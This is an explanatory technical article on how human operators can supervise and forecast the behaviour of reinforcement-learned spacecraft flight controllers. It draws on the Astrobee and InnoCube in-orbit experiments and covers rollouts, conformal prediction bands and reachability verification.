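# Supervising a learned flight controller that cannot announce its full trajectory in advance

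## Flight plans, learned controllers and the supervisor's job

A flight controller is software that turns measurements of a vehicle's motion into commands for its motors, fans, wheels or thrusters. On spacecraft it has nearly always been a control law, a formula that engineers design by hand and can analyse on paper. A learned controller replaces the formula with a policy, a function (usually a neural network) trained by trial and error in a simulator to compute each command from the current measurements. It usually stores no path that a human supervisor could review before the flight, and such reviews are a large part of how people supervise spacecraft today.

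The US Naval Research Laboratory's APIARY experiment used a learned policy to control Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot about 30 cm wide that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports eight manoeuvres in roughly seven minutes on 27 May 2025. These included an undocking, two rotations and two attempts to dock again, the second of which succeeded.

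In the LeLaR experiment, a policy controlled the orientation of InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin. The satellite turns by changing the speed of three small flywheels, called reaction wheels. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues report in *LeLaR* (2025) that on the first manoeuvre, on 30 October, the satellite settled to within one degree of its target on every axis after 114 seconds.

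### Planning and control

Suppose Astrobee has to leave its dock and stop half a metre away. Planning means choosing how it will get there, for example by moving straight out, gathering speed and then slowing to a halt. A person or a program does this first, producing a reference trajectory that specifies where the robot should be, which way it should face and how fast it should be moving at each moment. Control is the separate job of choosing the forces and torques that make the robot follow that trajectory.

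Control works by feedback. The controller compares the robot's present state with the state it should be in, commands a push to reduce the difference, and repeats the comparison a moment later. If an unexpected draught from a vent nudges the robot two centimetres to the left, the next few commands push it back.

Goal error is the gap between the robot's current state and the commanded end state. Tracking error is the gap between its current state and the state planned for that moment in its reference trajectory. Halfway through a perfect undocking, the goal error is 25 cm and the tracking error is zero. A robot without a reference trajectory still has a goal error but has no tracking error.

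Both numbers depend on the state estimate, the vehicle's own calculation of its position, orientation and speeds. No sensor on Astrobee measures its position directly. The robot's software estimates it by combining about 15 camera images a second with accelerations and turning rates from an inertial sensor, and by comparing the images with a stored map of the station. Alexandrov, Barlow and colleagues, in *Astrobee*, call this the project's biggest continuing challenge. They tested an earlier version of the software on recordings from 12 sessions aboard the station, and in two of them its estimate drifted more than 1.5 metres from the robot's true position. The replacement had no such failures. If the state estimate is wrong, the controller will steer accurately to the wrong place and report only a small error.

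The flight envelope is the set of states in which people consider the vehicle safe. Astrobee's envelope includes the regions of the station where it may fly. For InnoCube, the important limit is a rotation rate of 20 degrees per second about any axis. Faster spinning could strain the satellite's flexible antenna rods, weaken its radio link and make its solar panels less effective.

### Checking a path before the vehicle flies it

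On an ordinary Astrobee flight, operators on the ground watch the robot the whole time. The delay on the radio link makes a joystick impractical, so when they steer by hand they send the robot a target pose, meaning a position and an orientation. They set the pose by typing coordinates or by dragging a model of the robot through a 3D picture of the station, which shows forbidden regions, called keepout zones, as grey boxes. The control software blocks any target that lies outside the station or too near a keepout zone. For longer jobs, operators write a plan of several stops joined by straight lines, and the robot comes to rest at each stop. They see a preview of the whole plan before they run it, and can pause it partway.

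The onboard software runs more checks. The standard planner computes a straight line along which the robot speeds up and then slows down, and the software rejects the command if any part of that line comes too close to a keepout zone. During the flight, the software sends the trajectory to the controller in short pieces and keeps measuring the tracking error. Alexandrov and colleagues give example tolerances for the station of 25 cm along the way and 10 cm at the end point. If the robot strays further than that, perhaps because an astronaut has grabbed it, the software makes it brake and hold position. If the state estimate becomes unreliable, the software cuts the thrust and lets the robot drift, because braking requires a reliable velocity estimate.

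Astrobee has software that maps obstacles with a depth camera, but the team does not use it on the station. The software needs too much computing power, the robot is slow compared with the astronauts, and operators make sure that the path is clear before it moves. This arrangement is sensible, but it requires operators to know the path in advance.

Satellite servicing takes this practice much further. The Robotic Servicing of Geosynchronous Satellites mission, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, uses a spacecraft with two seven-jointed arms to inspect, move and upgrade other satellites. Human operators write the waypoints for its arms, each specifying a full position and orientation. According to Chapin and colleagues, a highly qualified operator needs hours to days to prepare and verify a single operation. They attribute this partly to slow flight computers and partly to the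 industry's preference for methods that engineers can prove correct mathematically. That preference is understandable because the hardware is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

InnoCube's standard controller, the hand-designed one, gives an idea of what such an analysis looks like. Reduced to rotation about one axis and stripped of refinements, it commands a torque

τ = −k_p θ − k_d ω

where θ is the angle between the satellite and its target, ω is the rotation rate, and k_p and k_d are positive constants. The first term pulls like a spring and the second brakes like a damper. An engineer who puts this torque into the equation of motion, I·(dω/dt) = τ with I the satellite's moment of inertia, gets an equation whose solutions all die away to zero, whatever the starting angle. So it is possible to prove, before launch, that the satellite will settle. Delays and the limited strength of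 the wheels complicate the proof, but engineers have standard ways of dealing with both.

### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

No comparably short proof exists for a neural network with several layers of 64 neurons, which is about the size of the networks in both experiments. The engineers have a training procedure instead. In reinforcement learning, the policy receives an observation (in Astrobee's case, its velocities and goal error) and returns an action, here a force and a torque. A simulator computes where that action takes the vehicle, and a formula gives the result a score, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely, and repeats the cycle many millions of times.

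*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy for controlling the Astrobee robot, trained on 10,000 simulated robots at once. The reward increases as the robot gets closer to its target position and orientation, with a penalty proportional to the square of its speeds. The reward has no term for the route, so a path that curves to one side reduces it only if the robot arrives later or moves faster.

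Training in a simulator leaves a simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how the vehicle behaves there and how it behaves in the world. The usual remedy is to train on many slightly different simulated vehicles in the hope that the real one falls somewhere among them. The InnoCube team, for instance, varied the satellite's moments of inertia by up to 15% on each axis. In orbit, however, each reaction wheel ignored commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds after being switched on, a delay the simulator did not include. The policy still reached its targets, which is encouraging, but Djebko and colleagues learned this by flying it.

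### Predictable motion and legible motion

Robotics researchers use the word "unpredictable" more narrowly than most people do, and their meaning is more useful to someone supervising a learned controller. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictability from legibility, which people had tended to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly infer it from the start of the movement.

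Their standard example is a robot hand reaching for one of two objects that stand side by side. Anyone who knew the goal was the object on the right would expect the hand to reach straight for it, but for the first half of that movement the hand could be heading for either object. Swinging out wide to the right makes the goal obvious almost at once, but it is an odd way to reach, so a movement that reveals its goal sooner can be less predictable.

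Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned this into formulas. They assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient, that is, to keep some cost C low, such as the length of the path. The predictability of a trajectory ξ is then

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

With cost as length in metres, a straight half-metre undocking scores about 0.61, and a wandering 0.8-metre route to the same spot scores 0.45. Changing the units changes the scores but not their ranking. Legibility reverses the inference, so the observer infers the goal from the path so far. P(G | path so far) is the probability that the observer would assign to the true goal G, and the sooner it gets high, the more legible the motion.

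An operator who has just sent Astrobee to a pose knows the goal, so predictability is what matters to them. Legibility matters more to an astronaut floating past, which is partly why Astrobee carries signal lights. Even when the goal is obvious, the motion can surprise an observer, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists abrupt replanning, jitter and implausible recoveries among the causes.

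APIARY supplied a mild example before the flight, in a simulated half-metre move. Astrobee's standard controller followed a straight line, while the policy drifted sideways on the way, although both travelled the right distance along the commanded axis. The policy's motion was less predictable by the definition above. But C stands for what a particular observer expects, and Dragan and Srinivasa name finding the right C for each observer as a key difficulty. An operator who has watched the policy drift sideways in twenty simulated runs will expect it to drift on the twenty-first. Predictability can therefore improve without any change to the controller, if the people watching get better forecasts. A predictable motion can still be unsafe, such as a straight line into a wall.

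### Approving, stopping and reviewing

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, divide supervision into different jobs by what would happen if the human did nothing. The human is a gate if the system does nothing without their consent, and a switch if the system carries on regardless but the human can stop or change what it does. Someone who reads the logs afterwards can only affect later flights.

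A supervisor cannot approve every action a flight controller takes. Astrobee's control loop runs 62.5 times a second. InnoCube's runs once a second, so a person would have one second to judge three torque values, over a radio link that exists only while the satellite is passing overhead. Even at a slower pace, approving each action tends to become less effective over time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes the familiar problem of rubber-stamping, in which people approve outputs routinely and no longer provide oversight.

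A gate can sit at a higher level, though. Baum and Laux point out that the same person can be a gate for one part of a process and a switch for another, as in a car that needs its driver's consent to change lanes but picks its own route. An Astrobee operator is in much the same position. The robot doesn't move until the operator sends a target or starts a plan, and then it flies by itself unless the operator stops it. A learned controller keeps both roles, but the operator consents only to a destination, rather than to a destination and a path as with the standard system.

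The supervisor therefore has to rely more on watching the controller and stopping it, which requires a working link and enough time. The station's link to the ground regularly drops out for several seconds to tens of minutes. The InnoCube team ran its first tests live, during passes of at most about 12 minutes. Later it uploaded lists of commands, and the satellite carried them out with nobody watching, in experiments of up to 15 minutes.

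For those flights the humans could only review the data afterwards, and reviewing is harder without a plan. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano, describes how autonomy changes this work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Operators there normally send up a fixed sequence of commands and later confirm that it ran as written. When software on board chooses its own tasks, they cannot predict which of many courses it will take, and must reconstruct what the spacecraft did before they can judge whether anything went wrong. The paper covers task scheduling rather than learned control, so the difficulty did not begin with neural networks and is not limited to them.

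People can also act before the flight by setting the limits within which the system may operate. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking, which happens too fast for a driver to correct, although somebody can still set the distance at which it triggers. InnoCube's limit of 20 degrees per second works the same way. Onboard software checked the satellite's rotation rate throughout each experiment and would have switched the policy off immediately if the rate had exceeded the limit, even without contact with the ground.

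## Why a learned policy has no full trajectory to announce

A flight under a learned controller is a long series of very small calculations. At each step the policy, written π, turns the current observation o(t) into an action a(t):

a(t) = π(o(t))

The action changes the vehicle's motion, together with everything else that is pushing on the vehicle at the time. If x(t) is the actual state and d(t) stands for disturbances such as draughts, the next state is

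x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), d(t))

where f is the physics of the vehicle and its surroundings. The sensors measure the new state, the software turns the measurements into a new observation, and the policy computes the next action. The trajectory is the list x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on. The controller contains π, but f and d belong to the world outside it, so the list comes into existence only as the vehicle flies.

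Suppose Astrobee, which has a mass of about 9 kg, is floating at rest half a metre from its goal, and the policy returns a forward force of 0.1 newtons. After one time step of 0.016 seconds, the robot is moving at 0.18 millimetres per second and has travelled just over a thousandth of a millimetre. The policy calculates the next force from the new position and velocity. A 30-second manoeuvre takes 1,875 of these calculations, and no part of the controller specifies where the robot should be at step 900.

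### Computing the whole path first

Three months before APIARY, another group flew an Astrobee using a neural network that did produce a complete path in advance. *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station* (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025) describes a network that took 20 numbers describing the start, the goal and an obstacle. It returned 76 coefficients, which defined curves for the robot's position, orientation, speeds, forces and torques over the entire manoeuvre. An optimisation program took these curves as a first guess and adjusted them until they obeyed the equations of motion, the speed limits and a minimum clearance from obstacles. The finished trajectory could cover 40 seconds at 20 points per second, with all 800 planned states available before the robot moved.

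This was useful when the network's first guess was wrong. If the obstacle was unlike those in the training data, the guess was usually unworkable and sometimes ran straight through the obstacle. The optimiser then had to repair it, which it could do because it had the whole path to check. But planning took about 1 to 14 seconds on average, depending on the task, whereas a controller running at Astrobee's rate has 0.016 seconds for each command.

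Neural networks can output full paths if engineers design them to. Many outputs fall between a full path and a single command. According to *ODE Policy* (2026), policies trained by reinforcement learning typically output one action per control step, while most robot policies trained to imitate demonstrations output a block of several future actions. Another common method, model predictive control, computes a sequence of commands, sends only the first to the vehicle, and computes a new sequence at the next step. An operator could look at such a sequence, but it would be out of date almost at once.

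Reinforcement learning doesn't rule out planning either. In *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers and described one formation-flying design in which a learned component schedules the manoeuvres for the full flight. But they found only two separate demonstrations of reinforcement learning in orbit, on Astrobee and InnoCube, and both policies output the command for a single step.

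### Inside the Astrobee policy

The policy that flew on Astrobee receives the robot's position and orientation errors relative to its goal, along with its linear and angular velocities. It passes these inputs through two layers of 64 artificial neurons and outputs six numbers, three for force and three for torque. Other software, which the APIARY team left unchanged, turns the force and torque into fan commands.

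A network of that shape has roughly 5,400 adjustable numbers, which take up about 22 kilobytes at ordinary precision, well under the 1 megabyte the team had available. It has no memory of earlier steps and no clock. If Astrobee passed through the same position at the same speed twice in one flight, with the same goal, the network would receive identical inputs both times.

InnoCube's policy receives 39 numbers, all describing the present or the past. They include the satellite's orientation error, rotation rates and wheel speeds, the magnetic field around it, and the previous wheel command. Many appear twice, once for the present second and once for the second before. Djebko and colleagues included the older values so that the network could infer how the satellite was responding.

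The future does come into training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network to increase the expected value of

r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …

where r(t) is the reward at step t and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The InnoCube team used γ = 0.95 with steps of one second when it trained the wheel controller, so a reward a minute away counted for about 5% of an immediate one. "Expected" here means averaged over a great many simulated flights. Training leaves behind a set of weights that do well on average, and the network keeps no record of any particular flight.

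A second network, the critic, helps with training. It has the same inputs and size as the Astrobee policy, and it outputs a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come. This estimate is the closest thing to foresight in the system, but the policy can compute its commands without it.

Stewart and colleagues give the formula for the part of the reward that depends on the goal:

reward = scale × (1 − tanh(error / threshold))

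The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the reward is highest when the error is zero. The threshold is the tolerance that Astrobee's own software uses to count a move as successful, which is 10 cm for position. With the scale set to 1, the position reward is 1 at the goal, 0.24 at 10 cm away, and less than 0.0001 at half a metre. For most of a half-metre journey, it is practically zero whichever way the robot goes. The policy learns to cross this distance because training gives early actions credit for rewards that arrive later.

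The team trained the policy in 22 stages, starting with a single fixed goal and gradually varying the goal's position and orientation and the robot's mass. On random goals in simulation, the policy that later flew succeeded in about 92% of trials, compared with about 10% for a policy trained without the stages. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached the goal to within 10 cm and 20 degrees, whatever route it took.

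### Two routes to the same place

Before the flight, Chapin and colleagues compared the policy with Astrobee's standard controller on two simulated half-metre moves. The first was on a model of NASA's granite table, where a robot on air bearings can slide and turn but can't rise or tilt. The sideways drift described earlier occurred during this move, and both controllers also turned the robot somewhat about the vertical axis.

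The second move was an undocking inside a simulated space station, where the robot could move freely in every direction, and the difference was larger. The standard controller hardly rotated the robot, while the policy rotated it considerably, drifted more in both directions perpendicular to the commanded one, and slightly overshot. In a later 0.3-metre test on the real granite table, the robot drifted and rotated similarly but still finished within the success limits.

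Rotation matters to an operator judging whether the path is clear. The 30.5 cm cube takes up about 39 cm from side to side when it is turned 20 degrees about the vertical, and any sideways drift adds to that. The operator could not tell from the command how much room the robot would need on the way.

The route also depends on more than the network. Stewart and colleagues repeated the simulated undocking with the robot 2 kg and then 7 kg lighter. The network and the command stayed the same, but the motion changed with the mass. The motion also changed under the standard controller, which began to oscillate when the robot was 7 kg lighter.

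### Four reasons for unpredictability

People who call a learned controller unpredictable may mean any of four things, some of which apply equally to controllers that engineers have trusted for decades.

| Reason | InnoCube's hand-designed controller | Astrobee's standard planner and controller | A learned policy of the kind that flew |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stores no path | Yes | No | Yes |
| Future disturbances are unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
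| It picks actions partly at random | No | No | Only if engineers leave this switched on |
| Its calculations are too complex to read | No | No | Yes |

InnoCube's hand-designed controller stores no path, but this is not alarming because an engineer can calculate the path in advance from the controller's equations. With the constants that Djebko and colleagues published, and ignoring delays, a satellite at rest 10 degrees from its target about its X-axis would be 2.8 degrees away after ten seconds and almost exactly on target after twenty. This is also a forecast, and it could be badly wrong. If a reaction wheel ignored its commands for the first 20 seconds, as InnoCube's sometimes did, the satellite would hardly have started turning by the time it was predicted to reach its target.

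Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) point out in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that nobody can compute an agent's future actions directly, even with full access to its policy, because the future states are unknown. Disturbances, which affect every controller, are one reason for this. InnoCube, for example, was unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's field twisted it during manoeuvres. The team used onboard electromagnets to cancel most of this effect, and trained the final policy with random errors of up to 25% in the cancellation. This prepared the policy for a range of conditions, but the team still couldn't tell from the training which of them the next manoeuvre would bring.

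Measurement errors have a similar effect, since the policy responds to the measured state. In InnoCube's simulator, a typical constant error in the X-axis rotation sensor was 0.02 degrees per second, which would add up to more than 2 degrees over a 114-second manoeuvre. Planning a path does not prevent such errors. Banerjee and colleagues found that Astrobee's state estimate drifted in parts of the station with few visual landmarks, even when the planned trajectory was optimal.

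Randomness is the easiest of the four to remove. Both experiments trained the policy with a form of proximal policy optimisation, in which the policy assigns probabilities to possible actions and the training program samples from them to find which actions work better. If engineers keep the sampling after training, the same policy can take two different routes from identical starting conditions. If they instead have it take the most probable action every time, as Chung and colleagues did, the same observation always produces the same command, although the controller still has no stored path.

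Complexity, the remaining possible reason, doesn't explain the missing path either. No one can look at the policy's 5,400 numbers and see that the robot will drift to one side, but InnoCube's hand-designed formula is readable and has no path in it. The network that Banerjee and colleagues flew is about fifty times larger than the Astrobee policy, and it outputs a path.

### Plans inside a network

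However, a network may develop something like a plan without anyone designing it to. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent with no built-in planning procedure that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Patterns in the agent's internal activity corresponded to future moves, and altering those patterns changed its behaviour to match.

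The fact that reinforcement learning produced a policy therefore does not show that the policy has no plan. However, the Astrobee policy is much less likely to have one than the Sokoban agent, which has a memory and runs several rounds of internal computation before each move. The Astrobee policy has neither feature, so it would have to rebuild any plan from scratch 62.5 times a second. Even if researchers found a plan, they would have to decode it before an operator could use it.

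A visible plan is not a fully reliable guide to what a system will do either. Chung and colleagues, again using Sokoban, studied MuZero, a system that searches through possible futures before each move. A separate program predicted all of the next five moves correctly 40% of the time without access to MuZero's search, and 87% of the time with access to the line of play that MuZero had explored most. But MuZero searches again before every move, and the new search can favour a different line.

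### Simulating the policy forward

If a policy always gives the same action for the same observation, engineers can still simulate its flight from the vehicle's present state and show the operator the predicted trajectory. They replace f with a simulated version, make some assumption about the disturbances, and repeat the loop until the manoeuvre ends. Chung and colleagues note that a perfect model of the world would give exact predictions, though they consider this impractical in most settings, and rollouts become less accurate as the model gets worse.

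Suppose the rollout is very accurate, and the operator has its path on the screen when a draught pushes Astrobee two centimetres to the left. The standard controller would steer the robot back to its line. Under the learned policy, the next observation contains a slightly different goal error, and the policy computes a command from that, so the robot continues towards the goal from its new position. The policy does not steer it back to the path on the screen, because that path is not one of its inputs.

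An operator can also count on the standard system to either keep the robot within 25 cm of the planned line or brake, provided that the state estimate is right. This commitment depends on the planner, the controller and the tolerance check working together. A rollout by itself is only a model's forecast, and the controller does not correct the robot's path to match it.

Engineers could close the gap by giving the simulated path to a conventional controller as its reference trajectory. Lu and colleagues describe a formation-flying study by Jin and colleagues that did something similar in the laboratory. The learned policies produced desired positions and speeds, and eight small vehicles on air bearings then followed trajectories computed beforehand. People could have inspected every trajectory before the vehicles moved, but the learned policies no longer responded to anything that happened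 during the run. Lu and colleagues point out that the experiment tested how well the vehicles followed a path, not how the policies performed in live control.

### Plans made on board

Operators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory can't predict what a spacecraft will do when onboard software chooses its tasks. Bhamidipati and colleagues describe how this happens with one such program, MEXEC. Operators send up a set of tasks, each with a priority, the conditions that must hold before it can start, and its expected effects on resources such as power. MEXEC arranges the tasks into a schedule. Shortly before each task is due, MEXEC checks whether its conditions still hold. If they aren't met in time, the task fails and MEXEC may have to make a new schedule.

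The test case was a simulated mission flying past Neptune and its moon Triton. If the spacecraft detected a plume erupting from Triton, it could add further observations, as long as it had enough power and memory left. The operators know all the system's rules, and its decisions are not random. But they don't know in advance whether there will be a plume, or what state the spacecraft will be in if one appears. They can run many simulations with different conditions and compare the real run with them afterwards.

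MEXEC makes a schedule, although nobody on the ground can know it in advance. A tool from the same laboratory replays the successive schedules next to the tasks the spacecraft carried out, so an operator can trace a surprising observation back to the conditions that led to it. The corresponding record for a learned flight policy is a list of observations and commands. To find out why Astrobee drifted to one side at step 900, an engineer would have to feed the recorded observation back into the network and change the inputs a little at a time to see which ones alter the command.

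## What can be forecast for the operator instead

An operator who cannot get the full flight path in advance can still get a forecast. The simplest forecast gives the goal and a likely duration, and the most elaborate gives a computed region that the vehicle cannot leave as long as certain assumptions hold. A more elaborate forecast usually takes more computing, and it depends on more assumptions about the vehicle.

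### The goal and the duration

The operator knows the goal because they sent it. Expected duration can be estimated from a record of how long similar manoeuvres took, without simulation. This estimate assumes that the vehicle will arrive, which Astrobee did not do on its first docking attempt, and it gives no information about the route.

A forecast that the satellite will reach its target within a set time can be reliable because the time limit is so loose. On 17 December 2025, InnoCube's policy made seven turns in a row from an uploaded list of commands. Djebko and colleagues allowed 120 seconds for each turn, in effect forecasting that the satellite would reach its target within that time. It did so all seven times, in 44 to 96 seconds.

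### One rollout

A single rollout, or forward simulation of the policy, takes little compute with networks this small. InnoCube's processor, a 40 MHz microcontroller, takes about 38 milliseconds to run the policy once. At one command per second, running the policy for a 100-second rollout on board would take about 3.8 seconds, plus the time to simulate the physics.

The operator gets a single path, which looks exact but depends on the simulator being right. The InnoCube team tested the simulator after the flight by simulating the same seven turns from the attitudes and rotation rates the satellite had recorded. A turn counted as settled once the satellite had stayed within one degree of its target on every axis for at least 15 seconds.

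| Turn | Settling time in simulation | Settling time in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 s | 44 s |
| 2 | 38 s | 92 s |
| 3 | 38 s | 66 s |
| 4 | 36 s | 44 s |
| 5 | 38 s | 96 s |
| 6 | 38 s | 74 s |
| 7 | 36 s | 44 s |

The first turn was short and started from wherever the satellite happened to be pointing. The other six were the same 120-degree turn. In simulation, each of the six took 36 or 38 seconds, a difference of one reading in data recorded every two seconds. In orbit they averaged 69 seconds, and the slowest took more than twice as long as the fastest.

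The reaction wheels are the most likely cause. When switched on, they responded after random delays of up to about 20 seconds, which differed from wheel to wheel. During a manoeuvre on 13 December, the Z-axis wheel responded first, then the Y-axis wheel, then the X-axis wheel. These delays could have held up the first of the seven turns but probably not the later ones, when the wheels were already on. But a wheel turning at close to zero speed also sometimes failed to respond to commands for several seconds and then jumped. On 8 December this happened to the X-axis wheel twice in a row, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle.

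The simulator included neither fault. The team could have added them afterwards but chose not to, because it wanted to show that the policy could cope with surprises. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap a better simulator would close.

The rollouts correctly predicted where the satellite would end up. In both simulation and orbit, it settled within one degree of the target on every axis and stayed there until the next turn began, although after the slowest turn that was only 24 seconds later. Feedback alone does not guarantee this accuracy. When InnoCube's hand-designed controller flew the same list of commands on 15 December, it settled within one degree on only three of the seven turns, and the team had to relax the tolerance to 1.8 degrees for all seven to count as settled.

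### Why the endpoint can be easier to forecast than the route

Suppose a steady draught gives Astrobee an acceleration a of 0.001 m/s² that the simulator leaves out. For a 9 kg robot this takes a force of 9 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a paper clip. If the robot simply replayed the commands from the rollout without reacting to its actual position, it would depart from the forecast by

½ a t²

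That is 5 cm after 10 seconds, which hardly matters, and 1.8 metres after 60 seconds, which is enough to hit a wall.

A controller with feedback does much better. If it is linear, meaning that its corrections are proportional to the errors, the offset x between the real path and the forecast obeys

d²x/dt² = a − c (dx/dt) − k x

The stiffness, k, is the strength of the pull towards the goal per metre of error, and c is the damping. When the robot comes to rest, both rates of change are zero, so x = a/k. With a stiffness of 0.04 per second squared, the final offset is 0.001/0.04 = 0.025 metres, or 2.5 cm. If the damping is 0.4 per second, just enough to prevent overshoot, the offset is 1.5 cm after 10 seconds and never exceeds 2.5 cm, however long the draught lasts.

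The same equation describes what happens after a single bump. If an astronaut's elbow displaces the robot by 20 cm without leaving it any extra speed, about 8 cm of that remains after 10 seconds and less than half a centimetre after 30. An operator can therefore predict to within a few centimetres where the robot will stop, even if they can't predict its position halfway there nearly as accurately.

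The Astrobee policy behaved somewhat like this. Chapin and colleagues found that on the station, as in the earlier tests, it undocked less accurately than a simulation of the standard controller but still finished within the robot's success limits. But the calculation above depends on a pull that grows in proportion to the error, which a neural policy does not guarantee by default. The network might pull only weakly, or in the wrong direction, at some combination of position and speed. Engineers can add steady pushes to their rollouts and see where the simulated robot comes to rest, but the results cover only the pushes and starting points they try.

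### Many rollouts and a band

The usual next step is to run the simulation many times with different masses, sensor errors and disturbances, and show the operator a band containing, say, 95% of the paths. More runs take more computation, but a computer can do many at once, as it did with 10,000 simulated Astrobees during training.

Even with a perfect simulator, a few dozen runs provide little information about rare failures. If 25 rollouts all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

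A more serious problem is that the band covers only the kinds of variation that somebody thought to simulate. A band drawn around the six simulated 120-degree turns would have run from 36 to 38 seconds and contained none of the real results. Simulating more sensor noise would have widened the band, but it probably would not have reached 96 seconds unless the simulations included the wheel faults.

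Errors measured on real flights can supply some of the band's missing width. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which describes a planning method for robots, does this with a statistical technique called split conformal prediction. The technique finds the largest scaled error in each of a set of past runs that were not used to build the forecaster. It then ranks these errors and uses one near the top to set the width of the band. Because each error is the largest in its run, the band covers the whole of a new path with the stated probability, rather than each moment separately.

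This method can be tried on InnoCube's settling times. The six 120-degree turns overran their simulated times by 8 to 58 seconds. If the overrun of a seventh such turn is equally likely to have any rank among the seven, the chance that it is at most 58 seconds is at least 6/7, or 86%. Adding 58 seconds to the simulated time gives a forecast of "at most 96 seconds", with 86% confidence. InnoCube had made the same turn two days earlier, and it took 52 seconds. But that day it also made a turn of about 160 degrees, which overran its simulated time by 74 seconds, more than the 58 seconds the forecast allows.

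The guarantee did not cover that turn. It requires past and future runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities, and a longer turn is a different kind of run. A 95% forecast would need at least 19 comparable flights, which is a lot for an experiment in orbit.

Changing the policy also breaks the guarantee, because a new policy produces different trajectories. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds an allowance based on how much the policy change could shift the results. The InnoCube team retrained its policy between the first flight in October and the December experiments, so it could not have used errors from the October flight without adjustment to set the width of a band for December.

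A band can also become less reliable when operators use it to choose among goals. If they run forecasts for ten possible goals and pick the one that looks safest, they are more likely to pick a forecast that is too optimistic. *JEPA-Shield* notes that its guarantee does not cover all the candidates at once.

### Asking for the chance of a particular outcome

Sometimes the operator cares less about the path than about a result, such as whether a drone will finish with enough battery. In competency self-assessment, the system estimates how likely it is to achieve an outcome the operator has specified. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, using a simulated fixed-wing drone that had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could. The drone chose its actions by model predictive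 control, with a learned model of its own motion.

The team simulated 25 rollouts in still air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. Each set took about 47 seconds on a laptop, and the analysis took less than a millisecond. In still air the drone almost always reached three targets and had an average of 52% of its battery left. In the wind it reached between zero and four targets, with an average of 2.5, and had an average of 27% of its battery left. The time to the first target averaged about the same in both conditions but varied twice as much in the wind.

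The still-air result also shows that an outcome can be easier to forecast than a route. The drone turned left towards three of the targets in some runs and right towards the other three in the rest. The average path would run between the two groups and represent neither turn, so an operator needs to see the separate paths as well as a band.

To answer a question such as "Will it visit at least three targets?", the software calculates

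score = (U − L) / (U + L)

U is the weighted sum of the probabilities of the outcomes that meet the requirement. An outcome that just meets it has a weight of one, and those that exceed it have more. L is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes that fall short, each multiplied by the size of the shortfall. The score runs from −1 to 1, and the team suggests showing the operator a label from "very bad" to "very good" instead of the number.

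The forecast of at least three targets scored very well in still air and about even in the wind. The forecast of finishing with at least 40% of the battery scored very well in still air and very badly in the wind. An operator could act on either forecast without knowing anything about neural networks.

However, the score depends on how far failed rollouts fall short, so it is not a probability of success. Suppose six rollouts out of ten visit exactly three targets, so U is 0.6. If the other four visit two targets, L is 0.4 and the score is 0.2, which counts as fair. If they visit none, L is 1.2 and the score is −0.33, which counts as bad. The chance of success is 60% in both cases. Treating a near miss as less serious than a complete failure makes sense, but an operator would be wrong to read "bad" as "will probably fail". Showing the chance of success as a percentage next to the label would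 help.

### Sets that contain every reachable state

Rollouts are samples, and Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, point out that no finite number of them can show that all trajectories from a range of starting states are safe. Reachability analysis can sometimes show this. It begins with a set R(0) of possible starting states, such as every position within 5 cm of the measured one, and calculates a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach one step later:

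R(k+1) ⊇ Φ(R(k))

Φ is one step of the vehicle and its controller together, and ⊇ means "contains". The software repeats this until the end of the manoeuvre. If none of the sets touches a keepout zone, no trajectory of the model can touch one.

An engineer can do this on paper for the linear controller in the draught example. A push that varies in any way but never exceeds 0.001 m/s² cannot move the robot more than 2.5 cm from the forecast. Computing the exact sets is intractable for a vehicle controlled by a neural network, as *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes, so the software makes each set somewhat too large. It can then report either that safety is proven or that the answer is unknown. "Unknown" may mean that the vehicle is in danger or only that the sets have grown too large.

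*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), part of an annual comparison of these tools, includes a test in which a rotating body is controlled by a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, the same size as InnoCube's wheel policy. The tool CORA proved in 5.2 seconds that the body would avoid an unsafe region, but only for three seconds of motion and from starting ranges 0.01 wide in each of six variables. A five-second flight by a small quadrotor, from a much larger set of starting positions, took 33 seconds to verify.

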